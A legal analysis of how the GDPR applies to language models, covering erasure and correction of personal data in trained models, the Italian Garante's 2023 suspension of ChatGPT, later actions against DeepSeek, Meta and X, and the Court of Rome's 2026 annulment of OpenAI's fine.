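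Correcting the dataset fixes an error at its source only if the error came from the data. It would help with Verbrugghen's bankruptcy, which gravelhound reported, but not with Holmen's case if ChatGPT made up the murders. Graßhoff and colleagues therefore insist that a controller must examine the model rather than infer its contents from the training data.

Lokke Moerel, one of the lawyers who compare developers with search engines, argues that rights over training data serve no purpose once providers remove personal data from that data. This is true only as far as the removal succeeds, because people whose data the filters miss still need those rights. Filters may well miss a post like gravelhound's, and OpenAI's reply to the Dutch complainant shows that OpenAI cannot find every mention of a person afterwards.

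An output filter takes effect immediately and doesn't change the model. Its main practical fault is that it is hard to target precisely. When Microsoft's Copilot produced false criminal allegations about the German journalist Martin Bernklau, a filter eventually stopped it from using his name at all, which is itself harmful to a journalist. Graßhoff and colleagues argue that filters are not erasure because the data remain in the model. They see a role for filters mainly in emergencies, when other measures would be disproportionate. Nolte and colleagues are more lenient and think some providers may be able to filter answers instead of removing data from the model.

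Machine unlearning can be exact or approximate. Exact methods guarantee that the model behaves as if it had never encountered the data, but a language model must then be retrained, or its training data must have been divided up in advance. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights to suppress what the model learned. Nolte and colleagues tried a related technique, editing, on GPT-J. They changed its completion of a sentence about the US president's last name from Trump to Macron. The edit worked for that sentence and did not affect an unrelated one about the Eiffel Tower, but the model still answered Trump when they reworded the question. If they had edited out Verbrugghen's epilepsy instead, a user who reworded a question about her health might still have learned of it.

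Staufer points out that people can often recover supposedly forgotten information by training the model a little more or by using prompts that get around its safeguards. Unlearning can also make a model worse at other things, and the damage may grow exponentially as the developer removes more data. In some experiments, researchers who could query a model before and after unlearning reconstructed the deleted data from the difference. Graßhoff and colleagues still call unlearning arguably the best feasible approach, but note that there is no standard way to verify it. The methods also require someone to know what the model should forget. Verbrugghen can name the bankruptcy and the diagnosis, but not everything else the model may have absorbed about her.

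Scholars disagree about whether anyone can demand full retraining. Juliussen and colleagues, whom Graßhoff and colleagues quote, argue that Article 17 supports such a request because no other method is proven to guarantee erasure. France's data protection authority says that a developer may in principle refuse because retraining costs so much. Nolte and colleagues estimate that the energy alone costs up to several million dollars. Article 17 contains no general exception for expensive erasures, so the French position depends on a broader idea of proportionality, including the freedom to conduct a business. It is hard to see how the law could work if one request could require a new model. But developers regularly train new models anyway, so they could filter answers now and leave the person's data out of the next training run. That compromise would partly help Verbrugghen, but only if the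 developer can find her data in the dataset.

France's authority also says that a developer may be able to show that it cannot identify people within its model, which would let it refuse a request altogether. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that this could become a loophole. Someone who sends in a prompt and the answer it produced has arguably given enough detail to regain these rights under Article 11.

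### The comparison with delisting

Search engines have dealt with erasure requests since the *Google Spain* ruling. A person sends Google the address of a page, and Google, if it agrees, stops listing that page in searches for the person's name. According to figures Staufer cites, Google receives an average of 47,000 such requests a month, 84% of them from private individuals. This works because a search engine's index connects words to documents, and its operator can change one entry. A model has no such entry, which supports Ruschemeier's objection to the analogy. Schrems cannot point to a fixed item, because the next answer may contain a different wrong date.

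Delisting is a modest remedy, though, because the page stays online and people can still find it through searches that leave out the name. A filter that keeps Verbrugghen's illness out of answers about her works in much the same way as delisting, which is the best argument for accepting filters under Article 17. That argument is weaker when the model has memorised the diagnosis, because the developer then holds its own copy, not just a link to somebody else's. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run them without the filter.

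### Copies further down the chain

Published weights create a further difficulty because companies adapt general-purpose models for email services, customer support and other products, and the public often does not know which model a product uses. Graßhoff and colleagues call these adapted models "models in the dark", since each may carry personal data to a controller the data subject has never heard of.

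A developer that offers its model only as an online service needs to update just one copy. If it has passed the model to particular firms, Article 19 requires it to inform them of a correction or erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. France's data protection authority also expects it to send them the new version. If it has published the model, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers of an erasure request, but no equivalent rule covers corrections. Users have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times, so informing everyone is practically impossible.

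Hamburg's approach would avoid most of this, because each company would be responsible only for its own chatbot. Verbrugghen would then have to find out which companies' chatbots repeated the diagnosis and approach each company.

### Whether likely text can be accurate

Article 5(1)(d) requires controllers to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct data that is inaccurate given the purpose of the processing. One might object that a language model makes no claims, and that it can produce a likely but wrong date of birth without malfunctioning. Hamburg's data protection authority accepts this objection for the model itself and does not apply the accuracy principle there, but it allows people to demand correction of the output.

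The objection fails for the output because the duty falls on the company, not the software. The company decides what to offer the public and which answers to let through. Its purpose matters because a false biography is harmless in a short story a user requested, but not in reply to a plain question about who Holmen is. The EDPB's opinion also recognises that personal data obtained from a model may be inaccurate because the model inferred them statistically.

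A company that relies on prediction cannot guarantee that every answer is true, and the accuracy principle does not require it to. The principle requires reasonable steps, which could include looking facts up, declining to give personal details without a source, and acting on complaints. Article 16 is stricter because it gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected and does not mention reasonable steps. OpenAI could therefore satisfy the accuracy principle with a careful system and still have to correct inaccurate data about Schrems.

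Lookup makes that correction more feasible. Hamburg notes that many chatbots add material from a database or a web search to the user's prompt before the model processes it. If ChatGPT took the date of birth from a web page, it could show Schrems the source, and he could ask the site's operator to correct the date.

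## Whether emergency suspensions are proportionate

When a company does not meet duties like these, a data protection authority can use its corrective powers under Article 58(2), which range from a warning to a ban. An order to comply by a deadline (Article 58(2)(d)) leaves the service available in the meantime. A complete limitation on processing under Article 58(2)(f) takes a chatbot offline, because the chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type.

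An authority does not have to try the milder powers first, but the principle of proportionality limits what it can do. Under Recital 129 in the GDPR's preamble, each measure should be appropriate, necessary and proportionate in the circumstances. The authority should also give reasons, hear the company before acting against it, and avoid unnecessary costs and excessive inconvenience.

Article 66 allows an authority concerned, in exceptional circumstances, to act urgently without waiting for the lead authority. It can adopt provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months. If it also wants urgent final measures, it must ask the EDPB for an urgent opinion or binding decision. OpenAI had no lead authority in March 2023, so the Garante could act under Article 58 alone and the three-month limit did not apply.

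### Erasing a dataset or a model

Article 58(2)(g) allows an authority to order erasure. Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, an authority can order a developer to erase the part of the dataset that it processed unlawfully. If that is impossible, the authority can, as a last resort, order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. It may consider whether the developer can repair the breach another way, such as by retraining.

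The opinion also addresses how unlawful training affects later use of the model. Suppose a developer had no legal basis for training on the post about Ilse Verbrugghen, and the model retains her diagnosis. If the same developer runs a chatbot on it, the authority decides case by case whether training and use have separate purposes and how far the original breach affects the use. If the developer relies on legitimate interest for the chatbot, the breach counts against it in the balancing test. A different company that deploys the model should have appropriately assessed whether the developer trained it lawfully, including by checking the source of the data and whether an authority or court has found a breach.

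If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to it, and the unlawful training does not affect its later use. The authority can still fine the developer for the training. How much a developer could lose therefore also depends on whether weights contain personal data. Hamburg's view would protect almost every language model from an erasure order, whereas under the EDPB's test the developer must first produce evidence of anonymity.

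### The ChatGPT order of 30 March 2023

On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. Chiara reports that it also exposed names, email addresses, billing details and partial card numbers of paying subscribers. OpenAI fixed it the same day and notified 440 affected users in Italy. Ten days later the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed an urgent order that temporarily stopped all processing of Italian users' data through ChatGPT.

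*The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four alleged breaches, none of which was the leak. The order applied as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to respond. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and offered to cooperate. On 11 April the Garante agreed to lift the limitation if OpenAI met nine conditions, most of them by the end of the month, and the service returned on 28 April. The investigation continued until a final decision in November 2024.

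| Alleged in March 2023 | Main conditions in April 2023 | Garante's decision in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No notice to users or other data subjects | A privacy policy that also covers non-users and is visible before sign-up | Breach |
| No legal basis for training | Stop relying on contract | Breach, because OpenAI could not show that it had identified a basis before launch |
| Inaccurate information about people | Tools for correction and erasure | Sent to Ireland as a continuing breach |
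| No age check | An age gate, then a plan for verification | Breach |

The Garante later confirmed two of its four suspicions in full and one in a narrower form. It left open whether legitimate interest could justify the training and also passed that question to Ireland. But whether an emergency order is proportionate depends on what the authority knew at the time and how urgent the danger was.

The case for urgency was mixed. The leak could not justify an immediate stop, because OpenAI had already fixed the bug. The other alleged breaches were continuing, but they had begun with ChatGPT's launch four months earlier. The lack of an age check looked most pressing, since the Garante thought children under 13 were receiving answers unsuited to their development. But the service returned with only an age gate, and Chiara notes that OpenAI did not sign its contract with the verification company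 Yoti until 29 September. If real verification could wait five months, it is hard to see why the whole service had to stop at once.

The order was also better suited to protecting ChatGPT users than people who had never used it. It kept OpenAI from collecting more chats from people who used the service normally in Italy. But OpenAI had already trained the model, and someone in France could still ask it about a private individual in Bologna. Non-users gained more from the conditions for lifting the ban, which required a notice addressed to them and a way to have their data corrected or erased.

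The order is most vulnerable on necessity. Pollicino and De Gregorio (2023), in *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT*, argue that a preliminary exchange with OpenAI could have avoided the ban. The Garante could also have used a stronger measure than talks, an order under Article 58(2)(d), without interrupting the service. The conditions it set on 11 April were largely improvements with deadlines, and such an order could have imposed much the same ones on 30 March. Or the Garante could have limited only part of the processing, such as training on Italian users' chats.

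It is uncertain whether a deadline alone would have worked as quickly. In the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), Theodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, credits the ban with producing a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age verification within weeks. He gives the ban too much credit for age verification, given the date of the Yoti contract. The other changes did come quickly, and Christakis doubts that OpenAI would have made them voluntarily. A binding order with a deadline would also have required them, but OpenAI might have complied more slowly while its service was still running.

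One episode supports that suspicion. The ninth condition required OpenAI to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May, after the service had returned. OpenAI ran a campaign without first agreeing its content with the Garante. The Garante found the choice of media inadequate and the duration far too short, and later treated this as a failure to comply with its order. This is a single example, and OpenAI called it a misunderstanding.

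### Reasons, coordination and the users' side

Pollicino and De Gregorio object that the Garante justified the order only briefly and did not mention how it took account of users' freedom to access ChatGPT. They think that involving the other board members earlier might have helped. The missing explanation is their strongest legal point, because without it neither a court nor a reader can check the balance the authority struck. The 20-day reply period is a related problem, because OpenAI could make its case only after the order took effect, which only urgency can justify.

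The complaint that Europe lacked coordination is stronger as a policy argument than as a legal one, because the Garante had no lead authority to consult. The regulator could still have asked its counterparts in other countries whether they planned to act. Coordination came after the ban, when the EDPB set up its ChatGPT taskforce in April.

Defenders can answer that the breaches were clear. Christakis, who questioned the size of the later fine, writes that at launch OpenAI had identified no adequate legal basis, fell short on transparency and had no age verification. Those failings support quite a forceful corrective measure, but they do not settle which one, because an authority can be right about every breach and still choose a disproportionate remedy.

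### Evidence on what the ban cost

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) tried to measure the disruption. They followed over 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared the change in activity in Italy after the ban with the change over the same days in Austria and France. This difference-in-differences design measures the effect of the ban if activity in the countries would otherwise have moved in parallel.

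The paper became known for its finding that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days of the ban. That figure covers only releases, meaning finished versions of software that others can download, by users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. On an average day 2.4% of these users published a release, and the ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity and the broader measures of output did not change significantly. Nothing changed for users without an affiliation either, and the fall in releases disappeared over the next three business days.

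Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced these results with a larger analysis. It covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison countries and compares the four working days before the ban with the four after it. Italian users' overall output did not change significantly, except that they closed fewer issues (bug reports and other programming tasks). Users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later became more productive. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days after the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving less experienced programmers faulty code that they were slow to recognise, but cannot rule out that ChatGPT was simply a distraction.

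The larger study gives critics little evidence that the ban did harm. It covers four days of public coding, during which GitHub's assistant Copilot and rival chatbots remained available, so it cannot measure the harm to a student or a small business, or the effect of a longer ban. It also uses account age as a stand-in for experience.

Many Italians also bypassed the ban. In the 2023 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day. Use of the harder-to-detect entry points to the anonymity network Tor rose by about 9% over the week. Pollicino and De Gregorio cite reports of a 400% surge in VPN downloads. Such workarounds reduce a ban's burden on users but also the protection it provides, because OpenAI again receives the chats of everyone who bypasses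 it.

### DeepSeek, Meta and X

The Garante had a stronger case for necessity against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. When it asked the two companies behind the service about their use of personal data, they replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. On 30 January 2025 it imposed a definitive limitation on their processing of Italian users' data. The milder measures available against OpenAI, such as an order to improve a privacy policy by a certain date, were much less likely to work against companies that denied the law applied to them. But a definitive limitation needs more justification than a temporary one, because it has no end date and the companies must persuade the Garante to lift it.

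The limitation was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, and had effectively excluded DeepSeek from the Italian market. A ban can push a company to comply only if the company wants to return to the market, and this one has not produced the kind of changes that OpenAI made within a month.

Ireland's authority took a narrower approach. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train on users' public posts. The pause lasted nearly a year. Before it started training in May 2025, Meta improved its notices and objection form, and added filters and measures to remove identifying details from the data. The authority used the time to obtain Opinion 28/2024 from the EDPB.

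X, formerly Twitter, was already using EU users' public posts to train its chatbot Grok. In August 2024 the Irish authority applied urgently to the Irish High Court to stop this. It was the first time a lead authority had used such powers over AI. X agreed to suspend the processing permanently, and the case ended in September.

In both cases the authority targeted training and left the service running, so users lost nothing they relied on. A partial limitation of ChatGPT might have worked the same way. The comparison is not entirely fair to the Garante, because Meta and X had subsidiaries in Dublin and an established relationship with their regulator, while OpenAI had neither in Italy. Negotiation also has a drawback, because neither case ended in a reasoned decision on whether the training was lawful, which other developers could have followed and courts could have reviewed.

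### The fine and its annulment

On 2 November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, 1.58% of its worldwide turnover for 2023, and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and on the internet. Besides the breaches already described, the Garante found that OpenAI should have notified it of the March 2023 leak, which OpenAI had reported only to the Irish authority. Christakis questioned the size of the fine, which was close to the €20 million imposed on Clearview AI, a company widely criticised for mass biometric surveillance.

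OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds, including the size of the fine and the proportionality of the campaign. On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026) annulled it on the first ground alone, that the Garante was no longer competent. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024, after the Garante had opened formal proceedings but before it issued its decision. The court therefore did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law or whether the sanctions were proportionate. OpenAI's challenge did not cover the 2023 suspension.

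The GDPR has no express rule for cases in which a company acquires an EU establishment while proceedings are under way. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, which the judge treated as authoritative guidance although it is not binding. Under that opinion, pending proceedings move to the new lead authority unless the first authority has made a final decision. The Garante replied that this applied only to continuing breaches. It had sent those to Ireland and kept the ones that ended before the subsidiary was recognised, including the failure to report the leak.

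The court rejected the distinction for two reasons. The 2019 opinion describes its subject as "mainly" continuing breaches, which the court did not read as excluding finished ones. The court also thought competence should be clear from the start, whereas the Garante's approach would require a judge to examine the merits of each breach to determine which authority was competent. None of the exceptions applied, including the one for urgent measures under Article 66. Other national authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Dublin.

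Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, object that the court took competence away from Italy without showing that Ireland had acquired it. A lead authority's competence comes from the company's establishment, and some of the conduct ended before OpenAI had one. The clearest example is the unreported leak. OpenAI had 72 hours from learning of it to notify the authorities, and it did not found its Irish subsidiary until 24 March 2023, four days after the leak. If Ireland cannot act on such a breach, no other authority can. They apply the same reasoning to DeepSeek, which about a dozen authorities were investigating in parallel. If DeepSeek set up an EU subsidiary and had it recognised a month before one of those authorities issued a fine, every pending case would have to stop, and the new lead authority might be unable to punish conduct that had already ended.

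ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the file "merely changes hands" and Ireland will presumably deal with the alleged breaches. The 2019 opinion gives this some support, because under it the lead authority continues the existing proceedings. But the opinion does not explain what gives that authority the power to punish conduct that had already ended. The gap is therefore a risk for one-off breaches around a launch, but it matters less for training and accuracy, where the Garante had treated the main questions as continuing and sent them to Ireland.

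A single judge issued the judgment at first instance. An appeal to Italy's Court of Cassation was still possible in June 2026, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Christakis and Monga want the Court of Justice to decide the question of competence.

The judge did accept that the Garante had lawfully opened its proceedings in January 2024, before Ireland recognised the subsidiary. This implies that the Garante was competent to suspend ChatGPT in 2023. If the ruling stands, a national authority facing a company with no EU establishment may lose jurisdiction over the case before it can impose a fine, while a suspension takes effect at once. That gives authorities a reason to suspend early, when they know least about the breaches and have had the least time to try milder measures.
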